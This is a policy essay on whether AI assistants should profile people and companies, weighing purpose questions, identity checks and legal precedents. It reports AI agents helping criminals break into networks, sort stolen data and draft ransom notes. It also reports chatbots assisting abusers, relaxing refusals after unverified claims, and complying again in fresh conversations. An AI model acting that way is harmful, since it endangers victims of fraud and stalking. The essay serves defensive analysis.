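State-backed hackers use AI to research organizations and individuals. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), AI was making attackers' reconnaissance more productive by the end of 2025. In one of Google's examples, quoted in Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up major defence and cybersecurity companies and map specific technical jobs in them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that a Chinese-linked group compiled details about individuals in Pakistan. Google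 saw no attack result directly from this research, though the group soon went after similar targets in Pakistan.

Some of this research consists of questions that look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts, probably originating in China, that asked ChatGPT where US federal offices were and how federal staff were distributed among the states. ChatGPT answered from public sources. The users also had it write emails offering paid consulting work to state officials and policy analysts. For one email, they uploaded screenshots of a LinkedIn profile and told ChatGPT to tailor the offer to that person's career. OpenAI thinks the users may have been trying to recruit informants. It could not tell whether they had sent the emails and found no evidence that anyone replied.

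If Harbour Dental has a team page, an assistant adds little by copying the names from it. It could add more by combining a job advertisement, a conference biography and a supplier's customer list to work out who approves payments. The most dangerous details in the chart are who approves payments, which suppliers regularly send invoices and when the manager is away. A fraudster would not need most of the other 38 or so names.

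### Schedules

People who fear a former partner often make a safety plan, which may involve changing their routes, asking a neighbour to watch the flat and taking down posts that reveal a routine. To take down the right posts, Mara needs to know which ones reveal hers. She may also need to keep the results from anyone who can open her account, since a former partner who still knows her password could find a finished timetable of her routine in her chat history.

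Honest strangers seldom need Mara's timetable, since a client who wants to meet her can ask when she is free. Public events, such as a reading at a bookshop, are an exception because she wants people to know when to come.

A stalker may need little more than the name of a victim's workplace. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, a company that sold personal information over the internet, to find out where a young woman, Amy Boyer, worked. He drove there and shot her dead as she left. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that stalking is a foreseeable enough risk that an investigator must take reasonable care before giving a client someone's personal information. The court also held that a person's workplace is not private if the public can readily see them there. Although Boyer's workplace was not much of a secret, Youens had not known it, and learning it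 told him where he could expect to find her.

Mara's schedule is probably less useful to a burglar than to someone who is after her in particular. Burglars tend to enter empty homes. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that someone was present in only about 28% of household burglaries between 2003 and 2007. But a burglar who doesn't care whose flat it is can ring the bell and move on if somebody answers.

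Documented cases of AI-assisted tracking involve states more often than former partners. Anthropic's 2026 report describes Russian spies who broke into companies that run hotel WiFi. They combined stolen guest records with data from guests' devices to choose whom to pursue, and were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. In another operation, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese government, the user had Claude locate Uyghur businesses and other points of interest in Syria. These cases show that attackers value locations, but because the hotel records were stolen, the cases are poor evidence of what someone could do with a blog. Chen and colleagues' experiments with volunteers are better evidence of that. A company would also find a stalker harder to notice than a spy ring, because he might ask only a few ordinary-looking questions.

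An assistant adds more to ordinary search when someone wants Mara's schedule than when they want the clinic's staff chart or accounts, because no single page contains the schedule. The danger comes mostly from repetition. Anyone who reads two years of her posts about Thursday trains can tell where she will be next week, which a post about last summer's holiday wouldn't reveal. She can protect a single trip by writing about it after she gets home, but a delay doesn't hide a routine. The routine is more dangerous still if other details show that she lives alone or name the station.

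### Finances

Many countries require companies to file accounts partly so that creditors, such as Harbour Dental's supplier, can look at them. Checking a company's finances also prevents fraud, for instance when someone checks whether an investment firm is real before sending it money. In a self-audit, the clinic's manager might look for errors in its credit record or for financial documents that staff have put online by mistake.

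Criminals use financial information to choose victims and to decide how much to demand. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the best-known AI case, in which a criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code scanned for weak points among thousands of VPN endpoints, which staff use to connect to an office network from outside. Once the criminal was inside a network, Claude Code extracted and sorted the records. It then analysed the stolen financial data to suggest a ransom, and wrote ransom notes that quoted exact figures from the victim's books. The ransoms ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, usually due within two or three days.

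Refusing to summarize public accounts would have changed very little in this case, because the criminal used stolen figures to set the price and chose victims largely by scanning for weak systems. The case therefore doesn't support refusing to summarize company finances. The assistant mainly helped with the break-ins, which fits a wider pattern. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts were used for.

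Better evidence of how criminals use openly available financial information comes from before they had capable AI. In 2022 someone leaked the internal chats of Conti, a gang that locked organizations' files and charged for the key. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries* that the gang paid for subscriptions to the business databases Crunchbase and ZoomInfo. It wanted to know a company's estimated earnings, its executives' contact details and how much insurance it had. An AI assistant could have reduced the gang's reading and perhaps replaced a subscription, but the gang already had the information.

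Fraudsters who target individuals often guess how wealthy people are from their interests. OpenAI's 2026 report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that aimed its advertisements at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The scammers later had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of how much they could take in the final payment. OpenAI believes they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though it could not verify the scammers' claims about their earnings.

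Having too little money can also attract attackers. The Chinese-linked operation in Syria used Claude to profile people who might be open to recruitment, based on messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. It looked for financial stress, separation from family and disillusionment. Revealing a private person's debt or recent inheritance may therefore put them at more risk than revealing their salary.

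A company's most dangerous financial details are usually unpublished, such as its insurance limit, its cash in hand or a large upcoming payment. Its annual accounts are months old when people read them, and it publishes them for outsiders to use. An assistant can help a supplier who isn't an accountant by explaining these accounts, while giving an extortionist little that they couldn't find in the company register.

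### Ranking the four

Nobody has measured the harms from these four kinds of material on one scale, so any ranking is a judgement. The table ranks them by severity of harm, difficulty of undoing the exposure, and honest demand from people other than the target, with 1 as the highest in each.

| Material | Severity | Difficulty of undoing | Honest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules | 1 | 2 | 4 |
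| Writing samples | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Staff structure | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Finances | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Schedules are the most severe exposure because someone can use them to find a person and injure or kill them. Mara can change her routine before that happens, though she may have to give up the choir or a regular job. Writing samples are the hardest exposure to undo because she can't make her former partner forget that the forum account is hers. Harbour Dental can make its staff chart much less useful to a fraudster by adopting the rule about phone calls, and its bank may be able to recall a payment if someone notices quickly. Harbour Dental's accounts were already public, so a summary leaves little to undo.

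The rankings of writing samples and finances depend on the exact request. Writing samples rank high for severity because they can be used to unmask anonymous writers. A request for the essays Mara published under her own name would rank near the bottom for severity and much higher for demand. Finances rank low because companies publish their accounts, but a private person's debts would rank much closer to schedules.

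The more harm a type of request could do, the fewer people have an honest reason to make it. An assistant can therefore be strict when strangers ask for someone's schedule and relaxed about company accounts without turning away many honest users or enabling much harm. Mara's case is harder because she may need to know what her own schedule reveals more urgently than any supplier needs the clinic's accounts.

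## Asking what the profile is for

If a stranger phoned Harbour Dental and asked who approves its payments, the receptionist would probably ask why he wanted to know. In purpose elicitation, an assistant asks the user the same question. A company might want this for three reasons.

*Tailoring* means using the user's reply to make the profile more useful. If a publisher says she needs a translator for a comic novel, the assistant can start with Mara's funniest essays, which it would have collected anyway.

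*Gatekeeping* means using the reply to decide whether to answer at all. The assistant gives the clinic's payment chart to someone who says he manages the clinic, but not to someone who says he plans to send a false invoice.

*Recording* means keeping the requester's reply so that someone can later hold it against them. The reply may not change the assistant's answer, but if the chart leads to a fraud, the company and the police have a record of the lie.

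Gatekeeping is only as good as the assistant's ability to tell a true purpose from a false one, because a fraudster who lies about his purpose and is believed gets the chart. The harm is smaller when a publisher misdescribes her novel, since she only gets a badly chosen set of essays.

### What a harmless reply is worth

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for the clinic's payment chart and 20 of them are hostile. The assistant asks each person what the chart is for, and 95% of the honest requesters and 90% of the hostile ones state a harmless purpose. The hostile rate is that high because a fraudster can write "I'm the manager" as easily as the manager can. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others.

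| | Honest | Hostile | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 980 | 20 | 2.0% |
| States a harmless purpose | 931 | 18 | 1.9% |
| Does not | 49 | 2 | 3.9% |

Of the 949 people who state a harmless purpose, 1.9% are hostile, compared with 2.0% of everyone who asked, so the assistant has learned almost nothing about them. If it refuses everyone else, it stops two fraudsters, gives the other 18 the chart, and turns away 49 honest people who ignored the question, took offence or explained themselves badly.

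Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. Let *p* be the hostile share of all requesters, *h* the probability that a hostile requester states a harmless purpose, and *g* the probability that an honest one does. Then

*hostile share among harmless replies = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × g)*

The assistant can treat the reply like the wording of the original request, multiplying the odds of hostility by a ratio, here *h ÷ g*. In the example, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so a harmless reply lowers the odds of hostility by about 5%. If honest and hostile people state harmless purposes equally often, the ratio is one and the reply doesn't change the odds, however sincere it sounds. To halve the odds, the assistant would need a question that hostile requesters answer acceptably only half as often as honest ones.

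Asking what a profile is for doesn't become more informative when the request is more dangerous. Suppose half of the strangers who ask for a private person's weekly schedule were hostile. If hostile and other requesters gave harmless reasons at the same rates as before, 49% of those who gave a harmless reason would be hostile.

A more searching question helps only if hostile people find it harder to answer than honest people do. The assistant could ask the supposed publisher which novel she has in mind. Ten years ago a liar might have had to think about that, but now any chatbot can invent a plausible novel. A former partner can supply details about Mara from memory, including some that a nervous but honest requester would leave out.

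Hostile requesters can also try again. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 99% of the fraudsters succeed within two attempts. The honest people who took offence may not try again. In that case, the group that stated a harmless purpose would include, on average, 19.8 fraudsters and the same 931 honest requesters. The hostile share would be 2.1%, slightly higher than among all the original requesters.

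### How assistants respond to claims they cannot check

These calculations assume that an assistant weighs claims correctly. In practice, assistants sometimes give unverified claims far too much weight or ignore visible signs of bad intent.

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six AI systems in December 2025 by asking them to write messages in which an abuser justifies things like tracking a woman or threatening her online. Each system received 1,600 versions of the request. Four systems refused fewer than 1% of them, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most.

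The researchers then gave the systems 300 pairs of requests that differed only in how they described the victim. In one version she was the user's wife, girlfriend or other partner, and in the other a stranger or slight acquaintance. One of the two stricter systems failed to refuse 4.4 times as often when she was a partner, and the other 10.8 times as often.

Those multiples look more alarming than the underlying rates. Claude failed to refuse only 3.4% of the original 1,600 requests, and most of those failures included a warning. The researchers also chose the pairs mainly from kinds of request where they had already seen failures, and both companies have newer models now. But a few unverified words changed the outcome, and in the wrong direction, since a partner usually knows where the victim lives and when she is at home. A relationship isn't a purpose, but if an unverified relationship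 can change an assistant's response, an unverified purpose probably can too.

Lyu and colleagues also told the systems, in the same conversation, that their responses were harmful, and the systems acknowledged it. When the researchers sent the same requests in new conversations, 96% to 100% got through again. A requester who gives a bad answer when asked the purpose of a profile can likewise start a new conversation and give a better one, unless the company keeps a record.

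In October 2026, a news story by Mehrotra (2026), *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, warned that chatbots could help stalkers spy on their victims. Its source is almost certainly *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, by Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), which covers the same chatbots. The study was mainly about how well chatbots advise people whose partners use technology to monitor or harass them. The researchers collected questions from earlier research and from Reddit and Quora, and some seemed to come from abusers instead of victims. All four chatbots in the study could assist the abusers. The two built specifically for victims of partner abuse answered two thirds of the abusers' questions.

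"Manipulative" is a misleading word for most of this, because the researchers were not trying to trick the chatbots and many of the questions were ordinary forum posts. They did tell the two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, that every question came from a victim, because they wanted safe advice for victims. The prompt therefore gave a harmless purpose alongside a question that suggested a harmful one. The researchers didn't test the models without that statement, so the study can't show whether it made them more compliant. Both models are also old. Still, asking about the user's purpose would do little to help an assistant that overlooks signs of abuse in the original question.

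Prakash and colleagues suggest one reason the chatbots did badly. Software for monitoring a child's phone can do much the same things as software for spying on a partner, and the two differ mainly in intent, consent and power. App stores permit child-monitoring software, so the chatbots often treated it as legitimate and recommended it, even though people can use it for abuse. Someone who wants to spy on a partner can easily claim the respectable purpose of parental control.

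### What asking can still do

Some hostile people reveal what they want. The forum posts in that study are evidence of this, but they don't show how common it is, because the researchers selected them to cover many kinds of abuse. A man stalking Mara may not think of himself as hostile, and may believe he has a good reason for wanting her schedule. If an assistant asks for his reason, he might say that she won't return his calls and he needs to be there when she gets home so that they can finally talk. An assistant that understands this reply should refuse.

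This suggests that the assistant in the invented example should refuse people who state a harmful purpose, but never refuse anyone for failing to state one. Refusing all 51 people who stated no harmless purpose isn't worth it, because 49 of them were honest and only two were fraudsters. But if both fraudsters admitted to planning a fraud, while the honest people only wrote "why do you need to know?" or skipped the question, the assistant could refuse the two and treat the 49 as though it had never asked.

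Even an optional question puts some people off. A reporter looking into the clinic's billing may not want to describe the story to a company that stores conversations. Mara might have to explain that she is afraid of someone, on an account he may be able to open. Almost everyone affected is honest, because honest people far outnumber dishonest ones.

Tailoring also mostly benefits honest people. A request to "summarize Harbour Dental's finances" could come from a supplier deciding whether to offer 30 days' credit or from a dentist thinking of buying the clinic. The supplier needs to know whether the clinic pays its bills, so the assistant should look for late accounts and court judgments over debts. The dentist will care more about the lease and who owns the equipment. Asking one question about the purpose can spare either of them a long answer to the wrong problem.

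Tailoring a profile to its stated purpose can also reduce harm, if the assistant uses the purpose only to narrow the answer. A supplier doesn't need the name of the person who approves payments, so a fraudster who claims to be a supplier gets the company's accounts without that name. He gains little from the lie, because the accounts were already public.

The protection fails when a purpose would justify the dangerous part of a profile. Nobody has a better reason to see Mara's schedule than Mara, so her stalker would claim to be her. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the same problem in political persuasion. In its example, a user says he is a 41-year-old father considering voting for a certain candidate, and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant may give him general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but it may not tailor the persuasion to him. OpenAI explains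 that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. By the same reasoning, an assistant can safely rely on a stated purpose when leaving information out of a profile, but it needs better evidence before including anything dangerous.

Recording what users claim is most useful across many requests. One claim to manage a dental clinic is unremarkable, but a user who claims to manage five clinics in an afternoon is almost certainly lying, and the company can see this only if it has kept the earlier claims. A user who lies to get a profile also deserves more of the blame for what follows than one who was never asked, and the record makes it harder for him to say afterwards that he meant no harm. This may help the police, and it may help the company in court, but it doesn't protect Mara when he arrives at her door.

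### Purpose in the companies' rules

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* defines prohibited profiling partly by its purpose. It bars users from compiling dossiers on individuals, or identifying anonymous ones, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". A separate clause covers people who build profiles from several sources to sell or pass on without the target's knowledge and agreement, but again only if the profile furthers another prohibited use.

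The policy makes exceptions for journalism, authorized security research and analysis that the target has agreed to. Without the exception for journalism, a reporter who exposed a dishonest clinic owner could violate the policy, because the exposure might count as "harm". The exception does not cover work that serves a prohibited purpose, so a stalker who calls himself a reporter is still breaking the rules, though Claude may not be able to recognize him.

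For schedules, Anthropic instead requires consent. Users may not track a person by monitoring their movements or online activities without it, and this includes "analysis of previously collected data". Working out Mara's week from two years of blog posts arguably counts as such tracking, and a harmless reason would not excuse it. The dossier clause protects only individuals, so a request for Harbour Dental's payment chart would more naturally fall under the bans on phishing and other fraud.

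These rules bind the user. They make lying about a purpose risky, because Anthropic monitors use and can suspend accounts, but they don't cover how Claude should judge a purpose it can't verify. The two verification programmes that Anthropic names are for some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, not for profiling.

Anthropic addresses the uncertainty in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse them. Others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is small.

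This approach shows how rarely asking about purpose would change the right decision. If every honest requester among the 1,000 people who want the payment chart gains the same amount, and every hostile one does the same amount of harm, answering everyone without asking does more good than harm as long as the harm from one hostile requester is less than 49 times the gain to one honest requester (980 ÷ 20). Among the 949 people who state a harmless purpose when asked, the limit is about 52 times (931 ÷ 18). If the true figure is 10, the assistant should answer them whether or not it asks, and if it is 500, it should refuse either way. Asking changes the right decision for them only if the figure is between 49 and 52.

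Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, if a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the assistant should normally assume good intentions and comply. It "should never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should solve this as a geometry problem, and asking whether the user intends to build the bomb counts as a violation. But if the user says he wants to buy enough explosives to fill the sphere, the assistant should refuse to do even the arithmetic.

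The rule appears in a section on illicit behaviour, while privacy comes under "restricted content", so it isn't obvious that the rule applies to profile requests. Even so, the two sections together leave hardly any room for gatekeeping. If a profile contains only ordinary public facts, no other rule forbids it and the assistant should comply without asking. If it contains private or sensitive information, the assistant must withhold that information. Asking would be pointless there too, because OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for restricted content, however good the requester's reason.

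Profiles like Mara's schedule fit neither description neatly, because each blog post is public and only the pattern across them is sensitive. OpenAI says that whether information is private depends partly on context, which leaves open whether context includes the requester's reason. If it does, purpose still matters, because it helps determine what is private.

The Model Spec allows the assistant to ask about the user's purpose in order to tailor its help. After refusing to give out the Toronto mayor's personal number, the assistant invites the user to say why they want to get in touch, so that it can help through official channels. In the Acme case, the business partnership likewise changes the approach the assistant suggests but not the details it withholds.

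OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec three times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule about intent in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though both included small edits that the notes don't describe. Mowshowitz found little change in philosophy in the October 2026 edition, so the approach has probably survived, though the sentence itself may not have. OpenAI admitted in the 2025 edition that its models did not yet fully follow the document.

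Anthropic's policy lets a reporter compile a dossier on a minister for a story. OpenAI's rules limit the reporter to information about the minister that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm, however important the story is. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply and much harder to cheat, but it gives honest reporters less information.

The arithmetic mostly supports OpenAI's ban on gatekeeping questions. The ban has a small drawback, because an assistant that never asks will miss the man who would have said openly that he wanted to be waiting when Mara got home. That matters only if the assistant would otherwise have given him her schedule, so a company that already withholds private people's schedules from strangers loses nothing by not asking.

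### Permissible purposes in law

For decades, legislators have protected personal records by requiring people who request them to state a purpose, and they have generally backed that requirement with penalties. In 1989 Robert Bardo, who was obsessed with the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, paid a detective agency to find her address. The agency got it from California's motor vehicle records, and Bardo shot her at her front door. Partly in response, the US Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1994.

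The Act forbids state motor vehicle departments to release personal details from their records except for 14 listed uses. These include court proceedings, safety recalls, insurance claims and checking information a customer has given a business. Wanting to get in touch with someone is not on the list. Lying to obtain a record is unlawful in itself, and people can sue for at least $2,500 if someone misuses their records. Businesses that pass the records on must note each recipient and the permitted purpose, and keep the note for five years.

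The penalties can make a stated purpose more informative. They lower *h* in the formula above, because some people who would lie to a chatbot won't put their name to a false statement on a government form. They also give the target a remedy if the lie is discovered. In *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), lawyers had used the Act's litigation exception to obtain the details of thousands of South Carolina car buyers, then wrote to them to recruit clients for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the exception does not cover letters whose main purpose is to find clients.

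The car buyers could sue because they had received the lawyers' letters. A stalker gives no such notice, and the threat of damages does little to deter someone who is prepared to kill. Liam Youens, who bought Amy Boyer's work address from Docusearch in 1999, shot her and then immediately killed himself.

*Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) is the closest precedent for a service that finds people on request. Youens placed orders over the internet for Boyer's date of birth, then for her social security number and place of work. To find the workplace, Docusearch used a subcontractor who phoned Boyer and lied about who was calling and why. The victim herself believed the false purpose and revealed where she worked.

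The New Hampshire Supreme Court said that an investigator's duty of reasonable care applied especially when the investigator "does not know the client or the client's purpose". An assistant that follows OpenAI's rule is almost always in that position. The case concerned a paid investigator and binds only New Hampshire courts, so it doesn't settle what an AI company owes to the people its assistant profiles. But a lawyer for such a person would cite it.

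A question alone probably would not have saved Boyer, because Youens could have said that she was an old friend. However, he ran a website where he wrote about stalking and killing her, and Docusearch might have found it by looking him up. Reasonable care could have meant checking Youens as well as asking him.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell credit reports to make customers identify themselves and certify what they want the reports for. The companies must also make a reasonable effort to verify each new customer's identity and stated purpose. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as small businesses. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said the sales had compromised the records of more than 163,000 people and led to at least 800 cases of identity theft. ChoicePoint paid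 $10 million in penalties and $5 million to compensate consumers.

The criminals had claimed to run businesses with a lawful use for such records. According to the Commission, their applications should still have aroused suspicion, because some gave a commercial mail drop as a business address and some applicants had faxed several applications from public places. ChoicePoint could have discovered these things without asking the applicants more about their purposes.

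## Checking that the requester is the target or has its permission

In ownership verification, the assistant sets a test that the target, or someone working for it, can pass and most other people can't. For example, Harbour Dental's manager can read email sent to the clinic, but a fraudster claiming to be him usually can't.

In the earlier example, 1,000 people ask for the clinic's payment chart, and 20 of them are hostile. We can suppose, again with invented numbers, that 400 of the 980 honest requesters are the target or have its permission, that 90% of those 400 pass the check, and that 5% of the hostile requesters also pass. The other 580 honest requesters are outsiders, such as suppliers, and cannot pass.

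| | Ask | Pass | Don't pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target or authorized | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Honest outsiders | 580 | 0 | 580 |
| Hostile | 20 | 1 | 19 |

Only one of the 361 people who pass the check is hostile, about 0.3%, compared with 1.9% of those who stated a harmless purpose. But if the assistant gives nothing to people who don't pass, it turns away 620 honest requesters, including 40 who were entitled to the chart but failed the check.

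The check turns away fewer honest people when few honest outsiders want the material, as with Mara's weekly schedule. Its benefit depends on the 5% figure. If half of the hostile requesters could pass, 10 of the 370 people who got through would be hostile, or 2.7%. That is worse than the 2% among everyone who asked, because the check would turn away most of the honest people but only half of the hostile ones.

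### Identity, control and authority

*Identity* means the requester is a particular person, such as Mara. *Control* means the requester can operate something that belongs to the target, such as Mara's email account or the clinic's web domain. *Authority* means the target, or someone entitled to decide for it, has permitted the profile.

Mara needs nobody's permission to look herself up, so proof of identity is enough for her self-audit. A clinic can't show ID, so its manager has to prove either control of something like its domain or authority to act for it, and different people often have the two. The freelancer who built the clinic's website probably controls its domain, but nobody has asked him to find out who approves payments. The dentist who owns the clinic could authorize that search but may not know how to edit a domain record.

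### What each check proves

The simplest check is for the service to email a random number and ask the requester to type it in, which proves that the requester can read that mailbox now. The service has to choose the address itself, for instance from the contact page of Mara's blog, because anyone can open a new account in her name and receive a code there. Even with the right address, someone who knows her password or is holding her unlocked phone will pass. At Harbour Dental, everyone on the front desk may share one inbox, so any of them could pass.

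For an organization, such as a clinic, a service can test whether the requester controls its domain name. The service gives the requester a random string to add as a text record in the domain's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, then looks up the entry to see whether the string is there. A stranger can't pass without breaking into the account where the clinic manages its domain, but the clinic's web designer can, and so can a former employee whose login nobody cancelled. A fraudster can also register a domain that differs by one letter and pass the check with that, so the service must make sure it is testing the clinic's real domain.

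A signed-in account proves that the requester has the login or is using a computer where someone else left the account open. How much this helps depends on the account. If Mara signs in to the AI company's chatbot, the company learns only that she is the same customer as last week, which doesn't rule out a stalker with a separate account. Signing in to the platform that hosts her blog is stronger evidence, because it proves that she controls the pages the assistant is about to read.

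An identity document links the requester to a legal name. Anthropic asks users of certain features for the physical document and rejects photocopies, screenshots and scans (*Identity verification on Claude*). It may also ask for a live selfie, so someone using a stolen passport has to resemble its owner. A skilled forger might still get through, and so might someone who can force the owner to take the selfie. A passport doesn't show where its holder works or which pen names she uses.

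Companies hire security testers to find weaknesses by simulating attacks. The testers carry a letter of authorization, signed by someone at the company, that names them and lists what they may test and when. The letter is the only one of these checks that deals directly with permission, but it is also the easiest to forge because anyone can type one. The service has to call the signer on a number it found independently, since a forger would put an accomplice's number on the letter.

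A genuine authorization letter can still come from someone who had no right to give permission. In 2019, two testers from the security company Coalfire broke into a county courthouse in Iowa under a contract with the state's court administration. They showed their letter to the officers who responded, but the county sheriff arrested them because he believed the state could not authorize a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

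### Have I Been Pwned as a working model

The security researcher Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their email address has appeared in a data breach. The answer can also help someone snooping on the address's owner, so Hunt asks for more proof that the searcher owns the address as the possible harm increases.

For most breaches, Hunt's data breach search service doesn't check that the requester owns the email address or has the owner's permission. Anyone can enter any address, one at a time, and see which of these breaches it appears in. In *The Ethics of Running a Data Breach Search Service*, Hunt defends this partly by arguing that an immediate answer is powerful for someone who is worried at that moment.

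Have I Been Pwned treats 87 breaches as sensitive, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, because people could suffer if others learned that they had used the breached service. One is the breach of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Only the verified owner of an email address can see whether it appears in a sensitive breach, and owners verify themselves by receiving an email at that address. Have I Been Pwned also sends notifications of new breaches only to the address they concern, so a jealous partner can't sign up to monitor someone else's address.

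Have I Been Pwned lets a company search every address on its domain at once, but only after the company proves it controls the domain. The service accepts any of four proofs: a DNS record, a tag in the homepage's code, a small file on the web server, or a link sent to a standard administrative address such as webmaster@. Each domain needs its own check, and verifying a main domain doesn't cover its subdomains. In *Passkeys, k-Anonymity Searches, Massive Speed Enhancements, Bulk Domain Verification API*, Hunt calls the DNS record "solid proof" of control.

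Have I Been Pwned's *How do I get started with Domain Search monitoring?* explains that even verified domain owners don't see the passwords or records exposed in a breach, though they do see which types of data were exposed. An impostor who passes the check therefore learns much less than he would from the breached data itself.

Many legitimate users have trouble with the domain check. In *Have I Been Pwned Domain Searches*, Hunt describes emails from people who can't edit their company's DNS, change its website or read any of the administrative mailboxes. He was tempted to ask whether they really controlled the domain, but many of them were legitimately responsible for security, so he concluded that control is "a bit of a nuanced term". They usually had to file a ticket and explain to a colleague in IT why an odd-sounding website needed the change. This is tedious, but it means a second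 person in the company has to agree, whereas the web designer at Harbour Dental could pass the check alone in minutes.

In 2023 Hunt stopped making users re-verify a domain for every search. This saves a lot of work, but a single check proves only that the user controlled the domain on that day. A service that relies on old checks needs a way to detect when the person who passed the check has left the company.

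An assistant could copy much of this by giving anyone Mara's published essays and asking for proof before it works out her routine. The link between the check and the data is hard to copy. Have I Been Pwned files its records by email address, so an email to that address reaches the right person. A profile request usually starts from a name, which doesn't tell the assistant where to send a code. The data protection specialist Andrew Cormack (2022), in *Comments on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights*, raised a similar problem for search engines, which hold information about people they have never dealt with. Before an assistant can check whether the requester is Mara, it has to find an account or address that it knows is hers.

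### Data requests in someone else's name

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, people can ask an organization for a copy of the data it holds about them. The organization must first check whether the requester is the person in the records. The law lets it use "all reasonable measures" to do this but doesn't list any.

James Pavur, a doctoral student at Oxford, bet his fiancée, Casey Knerr, that he could use this law to steal her personal information, according to Axios' *Hacking the vulnerabilities in privacy laws* (2019). Knerr, a security consultant, agreed to be the victim. *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019) describes how he wrote to about 150 organizations in her name, from a new Gmail address that looked like hers. He used only what a stranger could find or guess, such as her full name, email addresses and phone number.

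Pavur designed the letter to make checking awkward. It asked for everything the organization held, including backups and voice recordings, and hinted that Knerr suspected a data breach. It offered identity documents only through a secure online portal, which many smaller organizations don't have. The recipients also legally had only one month to respond and could be fined for wrongly refusing.

Axios reports that 83 of the organizations held data about Knerr. Around a quarter sent sensitive information without checking who was asking. Another 15% asked for something easy to steal or forge, such as a signed statement. About 40% asked for proof that Pavur couldn't supply, most often a login to Knerr's account or an email from the address she had registered. A few misread the letter as a deletion request and erased her account.

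Some organizations dropped or relaxed their identity checks when he argued. A large gaming company asked him to log in, but sent the data anyway when he said he had forgotten the password. A British rail operator asked for a copy of a passport, then accepted a postmarked envelope instead.

The letters produced more than 60 pieces of information, including Knerr's US social security number, ten digits of a credit card number, and a complete record of her train journeys over several years. One security company sent passwords from old breaches, some of which still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including one at a bank. Pavur sent the letters in two batches of 75 and used what he learned from the first to make the second more convincing.

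The percentages are rough because the experiment had only one victim and the researchers chose the organizations loosely. Pavur never forged a document. When an organization asked for weak proof, he sometimes sent a genuine item, with Knerr's consent, to see what a forgery might have obtained. He may therefore have understated what a determined criminal could get. A real partner would also know far more than he allowed himself to use.

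Several other research groups got similar results. *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of Belgian organizations using altered documents and faked sender addresses. In Germany, Cagnazzo and colleagues persuaded companies to change a victim's contact details, then requested the victim's data from the new address a few days later. *GDPR* (Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues, 2020) summarizes both experiments and reports another, in which the researchers registered at hundreds of popular websites and then tried to steal their own data using an email address that differed from the real one by one letter.

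| Experiment | Organizations tested | Gave data to the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Pavur and Knerr | 83 that held data | About a quarter |
| Di Martino and colleagues | 55 | 15 |
| Cagnazzo and colleagues | 14 | 10 |
| Bufalieri and colleagues | 51 that seemed to rely on the sender's address | 19 |

Bufalieri and colleagues attacked only the websites that looked weakest. The 19 that failed were about 9% of all the websites that had answered a genuine request. At least ten of the 19 noticed the address was wrong and replied that they held no data for it, but sent the victim's data once the researchers explained which account they meant. One website also changed the login on the victim's account to the impostor's address.

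The researchers then tested 25 websites that asked for an identity document. They sent a picture of a driving licence with everything, including the photo, blacked out except the name and date of birth. Twenty-one websites accepted it. The other four rejected it but accepted a copy too blurred to verify. Collecting copies of people's documents gave these websites almost no security.

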